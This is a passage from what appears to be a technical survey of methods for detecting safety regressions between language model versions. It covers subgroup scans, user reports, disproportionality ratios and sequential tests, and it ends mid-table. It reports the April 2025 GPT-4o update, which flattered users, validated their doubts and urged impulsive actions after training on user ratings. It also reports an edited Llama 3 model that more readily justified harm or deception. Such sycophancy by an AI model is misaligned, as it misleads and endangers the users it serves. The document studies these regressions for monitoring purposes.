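One test compared Llama 2 with a copy that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about values and personality, the method validated none of its 135 descriptions. On prompts that asked the model to complete statements about people and other subjects, it validated about 10 of 50, mostly because the altered copy gave vaguer or less accurate answers. The side effect therefore showed up on only one kind of prompt, much as a subgroup-specific drop would.

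In another test, the researchers edited ten facts in a Llama 3 model. Its yes-or-no answers to questions about values barely changed, but in longer answers it justified harm or deception more readily. This suggests that the method could find safety changes nobody had predicted. However, a validated description only helps to tell two models apart, and may describe a difference in style. Pope and colleagues also warn that the method can miss rare failures, because it is based on typical answers.

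Other work tries to reduce the number of prompts a developer must run. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) divides a test set into groups of similar cases, so that the old system mostly succeeds or mostly fails on each group. After a change, it runs a few cases from each group and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have become worse. This ranking beat a random order on software repair, but it relies on signals from coding logs, such as which files the model edited. A version for refusals would need different signals, and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) suggests these may be hard to find. Across six updates and six benchmarks, no single measure, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which answers would get worse.

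### Features that come from the text

A scan can only combine features that someone has recorded. *BehaviorBox* (2025) describes this limitation in early search methods. Test prompts may be labelled with a topic and a language, but real requests seldom state the user's age or dialect, so a developer has to infer these from the text.

Errors in the inferred labels can hide a drop. Suppose 200 of 2,000 prompts come from teenagers, and harmful answers have risen to 20% for them but stayed at 10% for everyone else. A classifier recognises 80% of the teenagers' prompts and mistakes 10% of the other prompts for teenagers'. The labelled group contains 160 prompts from teenagers and 180 from other users, and only 14.7% of the answers to them are harmful. The group's score is 3.7, compared with 8.9 if every label had been right.

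Human labelling is more reliable but expensive. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, reduced the cost by using an algorithm to choose which cases an annotator should check. The method achieved competitive accuracy on several groups of errors in classifying toxic comments, using 2% to 10% of the labels.

Subgroups can also be defined by the words in the prompts. In *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) searched a dataset of about 38,000 prompts, each with two model responses already labelled for safety. They grouped the prompts' vocabulary into 5,000 clusters of related words and treated the presence of each cluster as a feature. Their search took about six seconds and examined combinations of features that occurred in a random sample of prompts. Both responses were unsafe for 84% of the prompts that mentioned both law enforcement and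 laws. The rate was 80% for all prompts that mentioned law enforcement and 52% for all prompts that mentioned laws, so most of the effect came from the words about enforcement.

A scan can also flag a subgroup only because the judge model mislabels its responses, so someone should read a sample of those responses before the developer retrains a model.

### Groups that mean nothing to people

A subgroup can pass statistical tests without making sense. After the adjustment for prior offences, Zhang and Neill's scan also found that COMPAS overestimated the risk for women charged with misdemeanours whose risk scores were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. The predicted rate was 38% and the observed rate was 21%. It is hard to see why scores of 3 and 6 should belong to this group but 4 and 5 should not. The scan can choose any set of values, so it may leave out some that looked normal by chance.

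Zhang and Neill discourage such results by subtracting a penalty for complicated descriptions from the score. For the young men, the penalty lowered the score from 28.6 to 24.5 but removed race and the COMPAS score from the description, leaving two of the four features. A developer could also require ordered values, such as ages, to form an unbroken range. The simulations or shuffles must then apply the same penalty or restriction.

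After finding a subgroup, an analyst can check which parts of its description matter. In *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets*, Mulang', Ogallo and colleagues (2021) look for the smallest change to the description that makes the anomaly disappear. If replacing Hausa with French removes a drop in safety behaviour but changing the topic does not, the problem probably concerns the language.

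Broad descriptions, by contrast, can combine several problems. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method for image classifiers, favours small groups whose members fail in the same way over one large group that contains every failure. For language models, a drop across all medical requests might combine a new weakness on drug doses with an unrelated one on eating disorders, and the two would need different fixes.

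Some groups cannot be explained. Two of Bissoto and colleagues' clusters had similar recorded characteristics but differed by 6 points in accuracy. The researchers suggest sending cases from unexplained weak clusters to a specialist and using them to test later versions of the system. A developer could likewise keep an unexplained cluster of prompts as a regression test. Confirming the drop is harder, because the developer has no description from which to write new prompts. They would have to collect new requests from elsewhere and use the original clustering to identify which ones belong.

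## What user reports can show about a model version

The methods described so far can find a drop only on prompts that someone thought to write. Users make requests that no test set contains, and their complaints about alarming answers can reveal failures that the developer had no test for, sometimes within days of a release. But these reports come only from people who chose to complain, so counting them doesn't measure how often the model fails.

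### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the rollout to 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

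OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop it:

- Tests of the model's behaviour on fixed datasets generally looked good.
- In a small trial with real users, people seemed to like the new version.
- The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial.

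OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked the users who had spoken up. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) also links the rollback to widespread complaints. OpenAI was watching internal signals at the same time, so these accounts do not show how much the public complaints mattered on their own.

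User ratings and preferences, which recorded whether people liked an answer, helped cause the problem in training and then helped hide it in the trial. Complaints gave the opposite signal because they came from people who thought something had gone wrong. A developer that treats thumbs-down ratings as its reporting system could miss failures that many users enjoy.

The GPT-4o update affected users of all kinds, so many people posted about the same problem. Far fewer people would see a drop confined to one subgroup. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a language spoken by 0.1% of them would have had half a million users. If everyone complained at the same rate, that group would have made only one in a thousand complaints. The case shows that complaints can expose a failure that tests missed, but it doesn't show that they would expose one limited to a small group.

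### Combining individual reports

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that developers should not have to rely on complaints going viral. ChatGPT's sycophancy was easy to publicise on social media because anyone could produce a funny or shocking example, and OpenAI rolled back the update. Around the same time, Reddit users described people close to them developing "spiritual delusions" through long conversations with ChatGPT. Magazines and newspapers covered these stories, but OpenAI took no comparably decisive public action. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a rollback could not have fixed this problem so easily.

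They propose *aggregated individual reporting*, which has three parts. People affected by a particular system report their own experiences of it, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. For ChatGPT, a report might contain a transcript and the user's comments. The pattern might be dangerous sycophancy in the newest model, and the action might be a rollback. This differs from two established ways of collecting AI failures:

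| Method | What it collects | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregated individual reporting | Experiences of one system, from anyone it affects | The administrator looks for patterns and acts on them |
| Incident database | Mostly news events involving any AI system | Editors catalogue each event |
| Bug bounty | Flaws that participants find in a system | The company usually deals with each flaw separately |

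News coverage is a poor way to follow a model version, as the AI Incident Database shows. The database held 962 incidents and 4,743 media reports, with between 1 and 58 reports per incident, when Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed it in *From Incidents to Insights*. They warn that sampling bias heavily affects its statistics, and they cite criticism that media reports lack the technical detail developers need. A failure that affects a few thousand speakers of one language may never reach the news.

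The best evidence that combined reports can identify a subgroup comes from other fields. After COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Researchers later analysed reports to the US vaccine reporting system and found that the raised risk appeared to be limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysing the reports by demographic group from the start would have confirmed this sooner. They also describe a Mozilla study in which volunteers reported YouTube recommendations they regretted watching. The study found that non-English speakers were the worst affected.

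Collecting reports is not enough without the other two parts. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints as a whole, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them.

Who runs the system also matters. A developer knows which version produced each answer and can withdraw that version, but may ignore or conceal what the reports show. An outside body can put pressure on the developer, but knows little beyond what users write. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so their proposal has not yet been tested as a way to detect drops between model versions.

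### Three years of posts on r/ChatGPT

Public forums are a rough substitute for a reporting system. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of Reddit's ChatGPT forum, from December 2022 to November 2025. They used a sparse autoencoder (a neural network that describes each text with a few features from a larger set) and had a language model name the features and label the posts.

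Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. In the fitted trends, both rises began on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. However, the analysis allowed trends to change direction only on the dates of twelve major releases, so it could not have dated the start of either rise to any other day. Dai and colleagues do not claim that GPT-4o caused either rise.

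The monitoring method PuLSE checks each day whether a topic has become more than 5% more common than it used to be. It uses an anytime-valid test, whose false-alarm guarantee holds even if someone checks the data after every new post. With the chance of a false alarm limited to 10%, the earliest alert for therapy posts would have come on 29 October 2024, six months before the sycophancy rollback.

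That date depends on choices the researchers made with hindsight. They already knew that therapy was worth watching, and a monitor using features learned from the forum's first 16 weeks never raised an alert. A monitor for posts thanking ChatGPT would have raised an alert at about the same time as the therapy monitor, so an alert shows only that a topic has grown. Most of the therapy posts describe how people use ChatGPT rather than what it did wrong. Their growth suggests that developers should test emotional conversations more thoroughly, but it does not show that GPT-4o handled them less safely than its predecessor.

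Complaints about GPT-5 come closer to describing a specific version. In the week after its release in August 2025, 1,332 posts expressed frustration with a version, objected to the removal of GPT-4o or described lost conversations. At least 30.5% of these posts involved emotional use, whereas OpenAI researchers had estimated that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues.

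Some of these users were grieving for a model they felt attached to, and OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less warm. A complaint can therefore describe a change that made the model safer, so someone has to read the reports before counting them as failures. The posters are also unrepresentative, since Reddit users tend to be young, male, white and educated.

### Comparing reports with other reports

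A developer that receives 30 reports of a new version encouraging a dangerous decision cannot tell whether that is many without something to compare it with. Drug regulators have the same difficulty because they often don't know how many people took a drug. They usually use *disproportionality analysis*, which compares a reaction's share of the reports for one drug with its share of the reports for other drugs. A developer can likewise compare a type of failure's share of the reports for one version with its share of the reports for other versions.

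In this invented example, the new version has 1,000 reports and all other versions together have 10,000:

| | This failure | Other failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Other versions | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Total | 130 | 10,870 | 11,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* divides the failure's share of the new version's reports by its share of the other versions' reports:

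(30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (100 ÷ 10,000) = 3% ÷ 1% = 3.0

The *reporting odds ratio* uses odds instead of shares:

(30 ÷ 970) ÷ (100 ÷ 9,900) = 3.06

The 95% interval for the odds ratio of 3.06 uses the same formula for the standard error of log-odds as the earlier test for a drop, which here gives √(1/30 + 1/970 + 1/100 + 1/9,900) = 0.211. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from ln(3.06), then converting back, gives an interval of 2.0 to 4.6. This assumes that the reports are independent, so the interval will be too narrow if one person reports the same incident several times.

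Definitions of the proportional reporting ratio vary. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) groups reports by reaction. In this example, its formula would divide the new version's share of reports about this failure (30 of 130) by its share of all other reports (970 of 10,870), giving 2.59. The reporting odds ratio is 3.06 whether reports are grouped by failure or by version, so it is easier to compare across studies.

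The *information component* (IC) compares the observed number of reports with the number we would expect if versions and failures were unrelated. The new version has 1,000 of the 11,000 reports, so we would expect it to have the same fraction of the 130 reports about this failure:

expected = 1,000 × 130 ÷ 11,000 = 11.8

A common formula adds 0.5 to both counts and takes the logarithm to base 2:

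IC = log₂((30 + 0.5) ÷ (11.8 + 0.5)) = 1.3

An IC of 0 means that the observed number of reports matches the expected number, and each increase of 1 corresponds to a doubling of the ratio of observed to expected. Here that ratio is about 2.5, which is lower than the other two ratios mainly because the expected number includes the new version's own reports.

### Small numbers and shrinkage

A ratio of observed to expected reports can be huge by chance when it is based on very few reports. Dame, Belloni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Advances in Ontology–Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* that 1 report where we expect 0.001 gives a ratio of 1,000, and so do 100 reports where we expect 0.1. The ratio based on 100 reports is far more reliable.

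*Shrinkage* moves an estimate towards "no difference", and moves it further when there is less data. The 0.5 in the IC formula does this because it barely changes a count of 100 but greatly changes an expected count of 0.001. It is equivalent to starting with a weak assumption that the ratio is about 1.

| Observed | Expected | Ratio | Ratio after shrinkage | IC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
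| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.6 (−2.2 to 3.2) |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 168 | 7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) |
| 30 | 11.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 (0.7 to 1.8) |

Even after shrinkage, the single report in the first row has a higher IC than the 30 reports in the last row. Only the intervals show that the single report is weak evidence, so analysts usually judge a result by the lower end of its interval.

The *gamma-Poisson shrinker* uses the data to set how much it shrinks each observed ratio. It fits one distribution of true ratios to all the drug-reaction pairs in the database, then combines this distribution with the counts for each pair. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2025), in *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance for Simultaneous Signal Detection*, explain that most pairs have a true ratio close to 1, so the method typically pulls high observed ratios towards 1.

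Shrinkage may work less well for model versions than for drugs. A drug database can cover thousands of drugs and thousands of reactions, whereas a developer might have ten versions and twenty types of failure, which is little data for learning a distribution. A release can also change many kinds of behaviour at once, so it may be wrong to assume that most ratios are close to 1. Like partial pooling, shrinkage can hide a real failure that few people have reported.

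### When a ratio counts as a signal

In drug safety, a *signal* is a combination of drug and reaction that needs further investigation. Common thresholds are:

- **Proportional reporting ratio:** at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of departure from chance) of at least 4.
- **Reporting odds ratio:** a 95% interval entirely above 1.
- **Information component:** a 95% interval entirely above 0.

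The invented example passes all three, with a chi-squared statistic of about 31. If the new version had only 100 reports, 3 of them about the failure, the proportional reporting ratio would still be 3.0, but the example would pass none of the three. The interval for the odds ratio would run from 0.95 to 9.8.

The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of ratio. In *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2025) cite a comparison across several databases that often found this. They also tested how well the standard IC predicted later updates to the labels of 69 drugs. It flagged 50.1% of the reactions in a reference set built from those updates, and its Youden's index of 0.250 implies that it also flagged about a quarter of the combinations that counted as negatives. So even in the field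 that developed these methods, a signal is only a reason to investigate, and the absence of one is weak evidence of safety.

Haguinet and colleagues' own method treats reports of similar reactions as evidence for each other, so a few reports of swollen eyelids strengthen the case that a drug causes swelling around the eyes, and vice versa. The method raised the share of later warnings detected to 57.0% and produced signals an average of five months earlier than the standard IC. But the published figures imply that false signals rose from about 25% to 32% of the negatives. A developer could similarly combine reports that a model praised a delusion with reports that it encouraged someone to stop taking medication, though no one appears to have tried this.

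Checking many combinations of version and failure type also produces false signals. With ten versions and twenty types of failure, about five of the 200 combinations would pass the odds-ratio threshold by chance if nothing had changed and the intervals were accurate. Tan and colleagues describe a likelihood-ratio test that deals with this by comparing the highest score for any reaction to a drug with the highest scores in simulated reports. Zhang and Neill's subset scan makes the same kind of comparison.

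### Looking within one subgroup

An overall ratio can hide a failure that is concentrated in one subgroup. To look for this, an analyst can build a separate table for each subgroup. Suppose the reports in the example divide by language like this:

| Language | New version | Other versions | Reporting odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 12 of 100 | 10 of 1,000 | 13.5 (5.7 to 32) |
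| All others | 18 of 900 | 90 of 9,000 | 2.0 (1.2 to 3.4) |

The failure's share of reports rose in both rows, but much more in Portuguese. Dividing the Portuguese odds ratio by the other gives 6.7, with an interval of 2.4 to 18, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. This is the difference-in-differences calculation from the test for a relative drop, applied to reports instead of responses.

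This comparison doesn't require the developer to know how many users speak Portuguese. It also allows for stable differences in how readily people report failures. If Portuguese speakers always report this failure half as readily as others do, the difference affects both versions equally and cancels out. But a change in reporting habits between versions would distort the comparison, and publicity about a failure can cause such a change, as a later section explains.

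Splitting the reports by subgroup makes every count smaller, and the Portuguese result depends on only 12 reports about the new version. Splitting also requires knowing the subgroup for each report. A developer can usually detect the language automatically, but few users state their age or ethnicity when they complain. Guessing these details from the text would introduce the labelling errors described in the previous section.

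### Why these ratios give no rate of harm

All these ratios compare reports with other reports. They don't measure how many people used a version or how many it harmed, and a ratio can rise even when harm does not.

Suppose an old and a new version have the same number of users, and each receives 30 reports of dangerous advice. The old version also received 2,970 other complaints, mainly about slow replies. The new version fixes the delays and receives 970 other complaints. Dangerous advice now makes up 3% of reports instead of 1%, so the proportional reporting ratio is 3.0, although the number of such reports has not changed.

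The opposite error is more dangerous. Disproportionality analysis can miss a release that is worse in every respect, just as a test for a relative drop can. If a new version made every kind of failure three times as common, and users reported each kind as readily as before, each failure's share of reports would stay the same. All the ratios would be 1, so the analysis would produce no signal. A surge in reports of one failure can also mask a rise in another, as a later section explains.

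Developers have one advantage over drug regulators, because they know how many conversations each version has handled. If the new version received 30 reports in 10 million conversations, the developer could compare its rate of 3 reports per million with the old version's rate. This would reveal a general increase in complaints that the ratios miss. But it would not show how many users were harmed, because 30 reports could come from 30 harmed users or from 3,000 of whom one in a hundred complained.

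### Moving the method from drugs to model versions

No published study appears to have applied these ratios to reports about language model versions, so this use is only a proposal. In their r/ChatGPT study, Dai and colleagues made a similar calculation to compare topics. They found that 3.0% of all posts mentioned a recent decline in quality, compared with 6.6% of posts about companionship and 1.0% of posts about therapy. People who use ChatGPT as a companion may be quicker to notice or complain about an update, but the figures do not link the complaints to particular versions.

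The first difficulty is connecting a report to a model version. ChatGPT users usually cannot see which snapshot produced an answer, whereas patients reporting a side effect can read the drug's name on the packet. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. During the rollback, users could have received the old version, the new one, or the new one with a revised system prompt. A reporting form inside the product could attach the snapshot and system prompt automatically, but someone analysing social-media posts would have to guess them from the date.

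Developers would also need a stable list of failure categories. Drug regulators code reactions with an international dictionary, so two reports of the same reaction usually receive the same term. If a developer added a category for sycophancy only after a scandal, reports about earlier versions would lack it, and the new version would appear to have a new problem. The developer would have to relabel the old reports under the new list.

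The comparison group also needs care because one model version often replaces another, whereas many drugs are on sale at the same time. Reports about "other versions" may therefore come from earlier months, when different people used the product for different purposes. Comparing the first four weeks after each release would remove some of this difference. The comparison should also exclude versions that cannot produce the reported harm, such as text-only versions when the reports concern harmful images. Tan and colleagues give a similar example from drug safety, where a medicine taken by mouth cannot cause a reaction at an injection site.

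If a signal remains after these checks, the developer can test it directly. The reports describe the kind of request that went wrong and who made it, which identifies the subgroup. The developer can then write new prompts for that subgroup, send them to both versions, and use the test for a drop described earlier to measure how far the rate of safe responses has fallen.

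## Testing whether a subgroup is over-represented among reports

Disproportionality measures, such as the reporting odds ratio, compare reports with other reports. A developer that knows each group's share of users can instead compare it with the group's share of reports. Suppose speakers of one language make up 5% of users but send 20% of the reports about dangerous advice. Their *over-representation* is 20 ÷ 5 = 4.

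In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) present a test for whether a group is over-represented among reports, and show when over-representation implies that the group suffers more harm. They tried the test on real reports of vaccine side effects and simulated complaints about mortgages. No published study appears to have applied it to reports about language models, so the language-model examples here are hypothetical.

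### What the test asks

Reports arrive one at a time, and the test needs to know only which groups each reporter belongs to. The groups may overlap, so one report can count for women, for people under 30 and for women under 30. For each group, the test starts from this hypothesis:

group's share of reports ≤ β × group's share of users

The person running the test chooses β, usually above 1 because some groups may report problems more readily than others. With β = 2, the language group's limit is 2 × 5% = 10% of reports, and the test raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the true share is higher. For a group with half the users, the same β would set the limit at 100% of reports, which the group can never exceed, so large groups need a lower β.

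### Why an ordinary test fails when checked daily

An ordinary significance test limits the probability of a false alarm to 5% when a developer checks the data once. A developer who checks every day and acts on the first significant result has a higher risk. With a standard z-test and no real effect, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five equally spaced checks and 37% after a hundred, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue.

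*Who Drifted* (2026) reports how often repeated testing raises false alarms in a related task, monitoring a language model evaluation for changes over time. A z-test run after every observation flagged a change in 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

The developer could avoid this by waiting for a fixed number of reports and testing once, but users would remain exposed to any serious failure in the meantime. A Bonferroni correction for repeated looks at the data requires knowing the number of looks in advance. An anytime-valid test allows any number of looks, and Dai, Gradu and colleagues offer two such tests.

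### Counting reports with a sequential Z-test

The simpler test counts the reports from each group. After t reports in total, it raises an alarm if the group's count reaches this threshold, where u is the group's share of users, k is the number of groups and α is the permitted chance of a false alarm:

threshold = t × β × u + C × √(2.07 × t × ln(k × (2 + log₂ t)² ÷ α))

The first term is the largest expected count if the hypothesis is true. The second is an allowance for chance. In an ordinary test, this allowance grows with the square root of t. Here the log₂ t makes it grow slightly faster, which accounts for testing the data repeatedly.

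The constant C can take two values. Setting it to ½, the largest possible standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome, gives a guarantee that holds for any number of reports. Setting it to √(βu(1 − βu)), the standard deviation when the outcome's probability equals the limit βu, gives a lower threshold, but the guarantee is only approximate when there are few reports. Dai and colleagues call this second version asymptotic and therefore ignore its alarms until a minimum number of reports has arrived.

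As a similar precaution, vaccine monitors have sometimes required two or three events before declaring a signal, according to *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (2015). Adding such a rule without recalculating the thresholds makes the test stricter than intended.

In the language example, suppose there are 29 groups and α is 0.1. After 100 reports, the threshold for a group's count is about 33 if C = ½ and about 24 with the smaller C. If the group sends 20% of reports, its count would typically cross the C = ½ threshold after about 540 total reports and the lower threshold after about 190.

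### Betting against the hypothesis

The other test imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the next report will come from the group. Each report multiplies the gambler's wealth by:

1 + λ × (x − βu)

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1. In the language example, βu is 0.10, so with λ = 1, a report from the group multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and any other report multiplies it by 0.9.

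If the group sends exactly 10% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler's expected profit is zero. If it sends 20%, a typical run of five reports includes one from the group and multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.9 × 0.9⁴, or about 1.25. Growing wealth is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

In practice, the test tracks the logarithm of the wealth, ω, which starts at 0:

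new ω = old ω + ln(1 + λ × (x − βu))

It raises an alarm when ω reaches ln(k ÷ α). With k = 29 groups and α = 0.1, this threshold is ln(290) = 5.67, which the gambler reaches by turning 1 unit into 290.

The gambler has to choose λ before seeing each report. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) warns that a bet suited to a much larger or smaller effect than the true one can make such a test very weak. Instead of guessing, Dai, Gradu and colleagues adjust λ after every report with a method called Online Newton Step. A report from the group raises λ, any other report lowers it, and the adjustments shrink as evidence builds up. In the example, λ starts at 0, rises to its maximum of 1 if the first report comes from the group, and then falls to about 0.86 if the second comes from someone else.

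### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose the hypothesis is true and the gambler plans to stop on reaching 290 units. No strategy for betting or stopping can raise the average final wealth above the 1 unit the gambler started with. Let p be the probability of ever reaching 290. Wealth is never negative, so the average final wealth is at least 290 × p. It is also at most 1, so p is at most 1/290.

This result is *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) reports that he called it a theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler with 1 unit has little chance of winning a casino's whole fortune. The inequality covers the whole test, however long it runs, so a developer can check the wealth after every report without increasing the risk.

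With 29 groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 29 × 1/290 = 10%. This is a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups, and the test needs no further correction for the number of times the data are checked.

Statisticians call the wealth at any moment an *e-value*, a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. A series of these values is an *e-process* if it keeps this property whenever the analyst chooses to stop. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-processes to build tests for auditing AI systems. Dividing 1 by the highest wealth so far gives a p-value that stays valid under repeated checking. For example, if the highest wealth is 290, the p-value is about 0.003.

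The threshold is stricter than necessary if monitoring will end on a known date. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate a lower threshold for a fixed number of observations, but the guarantee may fail if monitoring continues past that number. A developer who knew how many reports to expect before retiring a version could use the lower threshold to detect problems sooner.

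### How many reports an alarm takes

The best fixed bet in the language example is λ = 1. (The formula for the best bet gives 1.11, which is above the permitted maximum.) On average, each report then adds this much to ω:

0.2 × ln(1.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.9) = 0.044

Reaching 5.67 takes about 5.67 ÷ 0.044 ≈ 130 reports, of which about 26 come from the group. The real test may take a little longer because it has to estimate the best bet, and chance can make the alarm come dozens of reports earlier or later. An alarm needs at least nine reports from the group, because each report at most doubles the wealth.

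Smaller groups take longer. In this table, every group is over-represented by a factor of 4 and the other settings stay the same:

| Share of users | Share of reports | Total reports before an alarm | Reports from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | about 130 | about 26 |
| 0.5% | 2% | about 1,450 | about 29 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | about 7,300 | about 29 |

The number of reports needed from a group to detect over-representation hardly changes with the group's size, but a small group takes much longer to send them. If two groups are equally over-represented, the test will therefore tend to detect the larger one first.

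The penalty for testing more groups is smaller than in a one-off test with a fixed sample, because the threshold rises only with the logarithm of the number of groups. For the 5% group, an alarm would take about 50 reports if that were the only group tested, 130 with 29 groups and 210 with 1,000. A developer with many combinations to monitor could limit the false discovery rate instead of the chance of any false alarm. *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (2024) does this in simulations based on reports of amnesia as a suspected drug side effect. Some of the drugs it flagged already had links to amnesia in the medical literature.

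### From over-representation to harm

A group may send more reports because the model harms it more often or because its members complain more readily. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues use the *report-to-incidence ratio*, the rate of reports divided by the rate of actual harm. They also use *relative risk*, the rate of harm in the group divided by the rate among all users.

The link between reports and harm follows in four steps:

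1. Over-representation equals the group's rate of reports divided by everyone's rate of reports. A group that files reports at four times the average rate will have four times its share of users among the reports.
2. In any population, the rate of reports equals the rate of harm multiplied by the report-to-incidence ratio.
3. Applying this to the group and to all users, then dividing, gives: over-representation = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ average ratio).
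4. If over-representation is at least β, and the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, relative risk must be at least β ÷ b.

In one example from the paper, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25. If the alarm is correct and the assumption about b holds, the group's relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, meaning it suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

The developer cannot estimate b from the reports alone. If the language group might be twice as likely as the average user to report a bad experience, an alarm at β = 2 implies only that the group's relative risk is at least 1, which is no evidence of extra harm. The developer would need a higher β or outside information about b, such as a survey of users who had a bad experience.

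Reluctance to report has the opposite effect. A group with three times the average rate of harm but half the average report-to-incidence ratio would be over-represented by a factor of only 1.5, and a test with β = 2 would have no power to detect it.

A developer can raise β after the test has begun. Testing β = 2, then 2.5, then 3 on the same reports does not add false alarms, because together the tests form a one-sided confidence interval for over-representation. Dai, Gradu and colleagues recommend starting with the lowest β allowed by the assumptions about reporting and raising it if alarms come quickly.

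### The vaccine reports of 2021

The researchers ran the tests on US reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order the reports arrived, to see how quickly the tests would have detected a known problem. They defined 29 groups by age and sex and used vaccination records to estimate each group's share of vaccinated people. Because the records gave age and sex separately, the researchers multiplied the two shares, which assumes that the sex ratio was the same at every age.

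They set α to 0.1 and began with β = 2. The alarms came at these points:

| Test, β = 2 | Men aged 18 to 29 | Males aged 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Z-test, asymptotic | 34 reports (22 February) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Z-test, any sample size | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |
| Betting test | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |

The younger group's alarm came later partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. With β = 3, the betting test still flagged both groups, after 80 and 302 reports.

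The order of the reports affects how soon a test flags a group, so the researchers also shuffled the reports 100 times. The asymptotic Z-test flagged a group within the first 100 reports in all 100 shuffles, the betting test in about 80, and the other Z-test in about 20.

The researchers chose β = 2 because they assumed that no group would mistakenly report myocarditis at more than twice the population's average reporting rate. Under that assumption, an alarm shows that some of the group's reports describe real cases, but not how large the risk was. The test also raised alarms at β = 3, so the conclusion that some reports were real would hold even if mistaken reports reached up to three times the average rate.

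The researchers also used hindsight when they kept only reports that mentioned myocarditis, because they already knew that it was a real side effect and that young men were most at risk. They suggest that doctors' case studies from early 2021 could have prompted someone to look, but an alarm on 23 March would have been possible only if someone was already monitoring for myocarditis.

Watching 1,000 possible side effects instead of one would raise the betting test's threshold from 5.67 to ln(290,000) = 12.6, so an alarm would take a little over twice as many reports. That increase is manageable, but the test requires a list of all the side effects beforehand, so a developer who had no category for sycophancy in April 2025 could not have tested for it.

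### Simulated mortgage complaints

The mortgage study was a harder test because many of the simulated complaints did not describe the harm being studied. The news outlet The Markup had found racial disparities in 2019 US mortgage decisions, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai, Gradu and colleagues used the same data to test whether complaints from rejected applicants could have revealed these disparities. They took about 183,000 rejected applications to three large lenders and defined 115 groups by race, sex and age.

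In the simulation, applicants were harmed if they were rejected despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. There were three patterns of complaint. In the first, applicants with healthier finances were more likely to complain, and the probability rose from 10% for the weakest finances to 90% for the healthiest. In the second, every rejected applicant complained. In the third, applicants with weaker finances were more likely to complain, so most reports came from people who had not suffered this harm.

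The researchers had the full data, so they could calculate the true b for each pattern and the true relative risk of each flagged group. These are the betting test's averages over 100 random orderings:

| Who complained most | True b | First alarm, β = 1.2 | Relative risk of flagged group | First alarm, β = 1.8 | Relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier finances | 1.4 | 638 reports | 1.70 | 16,425 reports | 1.98 |
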